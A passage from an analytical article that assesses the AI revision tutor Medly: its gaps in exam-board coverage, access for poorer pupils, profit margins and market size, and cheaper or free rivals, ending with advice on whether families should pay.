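Scotland is a bigger gap. More than 148,700 students there received exam results in August 2026, according to STV News' *Results Day* (2026), or about 9% of the UK total. Most Scottish pupils take National 5s at about 16 and then Highers. National 5s had 82,730 candidates in 2026, according to Qualifications Scotland's *Provisional Candidate Attainment Summary 2026* (2026). Medly's descriptions of its product mention GCSEs, A-levels, the International Baccalaureate and American exams, but not National 5s or Highers. A Scottish student could still use it to learn how photosynthesis works, but the marking would follow another country's rules, which removes Medly's main advantage over a general chatbot. GCSEPod,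 which sells revision material to more than 1,700 schools, lists resources for Scottish courses, so the market isn't too small for every company.

Medly may only partly cover Wales and Northern Ireland. MyEdSpace lists its exam boards as AQA, Edexcel, OCR and CIE, the Cambridge board for international exams. The list doesn't include WJEC, the main board in Wales, CCEA, the main board in Northern Ireland, or Eduqas, the brand WJEC uses in England.

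Even students whose exam board Medly covers will find some subjects missing. The average GCSE candidate took about 5.5 subjects in 2026, and typical Year 11 pupils took more. A student taking French, religious studies and computer science alongside the core subjects would need another resource for those three.

### Would poorer pupils use it?

Price is the most obvious obstacle. At £24.99 a month, the app costs much less than a tutor, but a family that has never paid for tuition will compare it with spending nothing. A teenager may also need a parent who has a bank card and thinks the app is worth trying.

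Access also depends on equipment. Medly AI says on its website that the product "works best on big screens" and recommends a computer. A pupil with only a phone can use the mobile app, which is also cheaper, at £9.99 a month or £95.90 a year according to its UK App Store listing. But in late 2025 the app was mainly for multiple-choice questions, so the pupils who most need help with an eight-mark question may have the worst device for practising it. Maths is even harder to practise without a tablet and stylus.

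A written chat does have an advantage in a crowded home, because it makes no noise and a pupil can stop and start when the kitchen table is free. A spoken AI tutor or a human tutor on a video call needs a quieter room.

Pupils also need to know how to use AI well. The University of Exeter's *New support for students and teachers* says many sixth-form and college teachers lack confidence in their knowledge of AI, and that the resulting gaps in support are likely to be greatest in under-resourced areas. The university offers free online training, but those who enrol may not be the ones who need it most.

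Motivation may matter more than any of this. An app at home only helps students who open it, and pupils who have fallen behind are often the least willing to. In the Sierra Leone trial, stronger pupils gained more from the AI. If the same happens with home subscriptions, a cheap tutor could raise average grades and still widen the gap between rich and poor. Medly doesn't appear to have published the share of its users who qualify for free school meals, which would be the simplest check on its claim to widen access.

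Schools are better placed to reach poorer pupils because they choose who takes part, provide the computers and set aside the time. The Sutton Trust found that 22% of the worst-off pupils had received one-to-one or small-group tutoring at school, compared with 19% of the best-off, whereas private tuition is more common among better-off pupils. Third Space Learning says half the pupils who use Skye, its spoken AI maths tutor, are disadvantaged.

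A school licence can also be much cheaper per pupil. Skye costs from £3,500 per school per year, however many pupils use it. A school with 100 users would pay £35 per pupil, although Skye only covers maths. England has roughly 3,500 state secondary schools, so licensing Skye for all of them at the starting price would cost about £12 million a year. Buying Medly's £200 pass for each of the 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in the government's target would cost £90 million, though a government would expect a large discount.

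Third Space Learning's founder, Tom Hooper, goes further and says "on-demand chat tutoring" doesn't work. He sells the alternative to schools and gives no evidence on that page for the claim. But Medly's home product is on-demand chat, and the trials that went well mostly had a teacher or a timetable to keep pupils going.

### Can Medly make money?

In February 2025 Samra told London TechWatch that Medly's profit margins were 55% on consumer subscriptions and 45% on sales to organisations such as schools. The second figure must have been a forecast, because Samra listed "begin B2B sales to educational institutions" among the goals for the next six months. If the forecast was right, selling to schools would reach more poor pupils but earn Medly less profit per pound of sales than selling to families.

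Samra was probably describing gross margins, which leave out salaries and most marketing. A monthly subscription of £24.99 is worth £20.83 to the company after VAT. With a 55% margin, the direct costs of serving that student are:

£20.83 × 45% = £9.37 a month

A student who exchanges 30 messages a day exchanges about 900 a month, so each message could cost about 1p before the margin fell below 55%. That seems achievable, because marking a whole exam paper with an ordinary LLM costs 12 cents at most, and a short reply should cost much less. A tutor that passes each message through several models, or reprocesses a long chat history every time, will cost more.

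The 2025 margins could look better than they were because Microsoft's credits were paying for some of Medly's AI, and the company may not have counted that as a cost. The margins also cover only subscriptions, while free users produce costs and no revenue. A daily cap on their AI use limits that expense.

Medly hasn't said how many people pay. Suppose 10% of the 90,000 monthly users bought the £150 pass (an invented share). After VAT, that would bring in:

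9,000 × £125 = £1.1 million a year

The August round, at £5.9 million, is about five times as much. Medly also loses its customers when their exams are over. A GCSE student is unlikely to pay for more than two years, and only some go on to A-levels, so the company has to find new customers every autumn. This helps explain its interest in university students and American exams.

The size of the market is less certain than the company suggests. Samra put UK private tutoring at £7 billion a year. England, Wales and Northern Ireland have about 5.5 million people aged 11 to 17. If 13% of them have a tutor in a given year, that is about 720,000 people. Each would have to spend nearly £10,000 a year to reach £7 billion, enough for almost 200 hours of tutoring at £50 an hour. Primary pupils, private-school pupils and adults account for some of the money, but the estimate still looks high.

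### Cheaper and free rivals

Several revision companies charge less than Medly. Adapt builds a revision timetable and provides notes, SnapRevise lists an AI tutor among its features, and Tutopiya's AI Buddy focuses on international GCSEs. Atom Learning and Up Learn's *Pricing* show that some families will pay much more.

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| AI Buddy (Tutopiya) | About £20 a year |
| SnapRevise | £48 to £99 a year |
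| Adapt | £89.99 until August 2027, or from £9.99 a month |
| Medly | £200 until summer 2027, or £24.99 a month |
| Atom Learning, GCSE | £39.99 to £69.99 a month |
| Up Learn, A-level | £74.99 to £99.99 a month, with a money-back guarantee |

These products differ too much for the table to show which is the best value, but it does show that Medly can't raise its price much without competing against companies that offer full video courses.

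Other rivals cost nothing. Maths Genie, a free site that many students already use for past papers, now lists an AI helper and answer marking. Dr Frost Maths, a charity, gives individual students its core features for free. ScholaFly has 790 free GCSE video lessons, sorted by exam board, and plans a revision app for 2027.

Publishers already own trusted material, an advantage Medly can't easily match. Oxford University Press worked with an outside technology company to add an AI tutor to its revision guides. The pilot covered AQA GCSE science and was free for the summer 2025 exams, according to the publisher's *Offering AI-powered interactive revision with Oxford Revise Exam Tutor* (2025). Pearson is potentially the most dangerous competitor because it owns Edexcel, which gives it real exam papers, their mark schemes and a large stock of marked scripts.

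General chatbots may take the most customers. ChatGPT has a study mode similar to Gemini's Guided Learning, and students can use both for free. Investors still fund specialist tutors, however. *Memrise founders raise $3.3M for Mindmax, an AI tutor for exams* (Stanciuc, 2026), a report from November, covers another new London company, but its first product is for professional exams, which employers or working adults can pay for.

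### Is it worth paying for?

A careful student can already put together much of what Medly sells. Exam boards publish past papers and mark schemes, and a free chatbot can mark an answer against them, much as ordinary models did in Medly's own marking study. The student has to type or photograph the answer, paste in the right mark scheme and ask for hints instead of solutions, which takes a minute or two per question.

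Saving those minutes is a large part of the case for paying. A tired 16-year-old is more likely to do ten questions if the next one appears automatically with the right mark scheme attached. Medly also records a student's weak topics across the whole specification, which few students would do by hand. The Python trial in Taipei suggests that choosing the next problem well can improve results. New questions in the style of the right exam board are also useful to a student who has finished all the past papers. And a student can leave a chatbot's study mode with one click and have the ordinary mode simply write the answer.

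Competitors could copy all of this without much difficulty, and chatbots increasingly keep track of what their users have done before. The subscription is easiest to justify for students who will write a lot of answers, in several subjects that Medly covers, and who wouldn't organise the practice themselves. It makes much less sense for students who need help only with maths, where the free sites are strongest, or who mainly want topics explained.

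Families can use the free version to find out which group a student belongs to. If the student keeps reaching the daily cap on AI features, a month's subscription is a small risk. If they rarely reach it, they don't need unlimited access.
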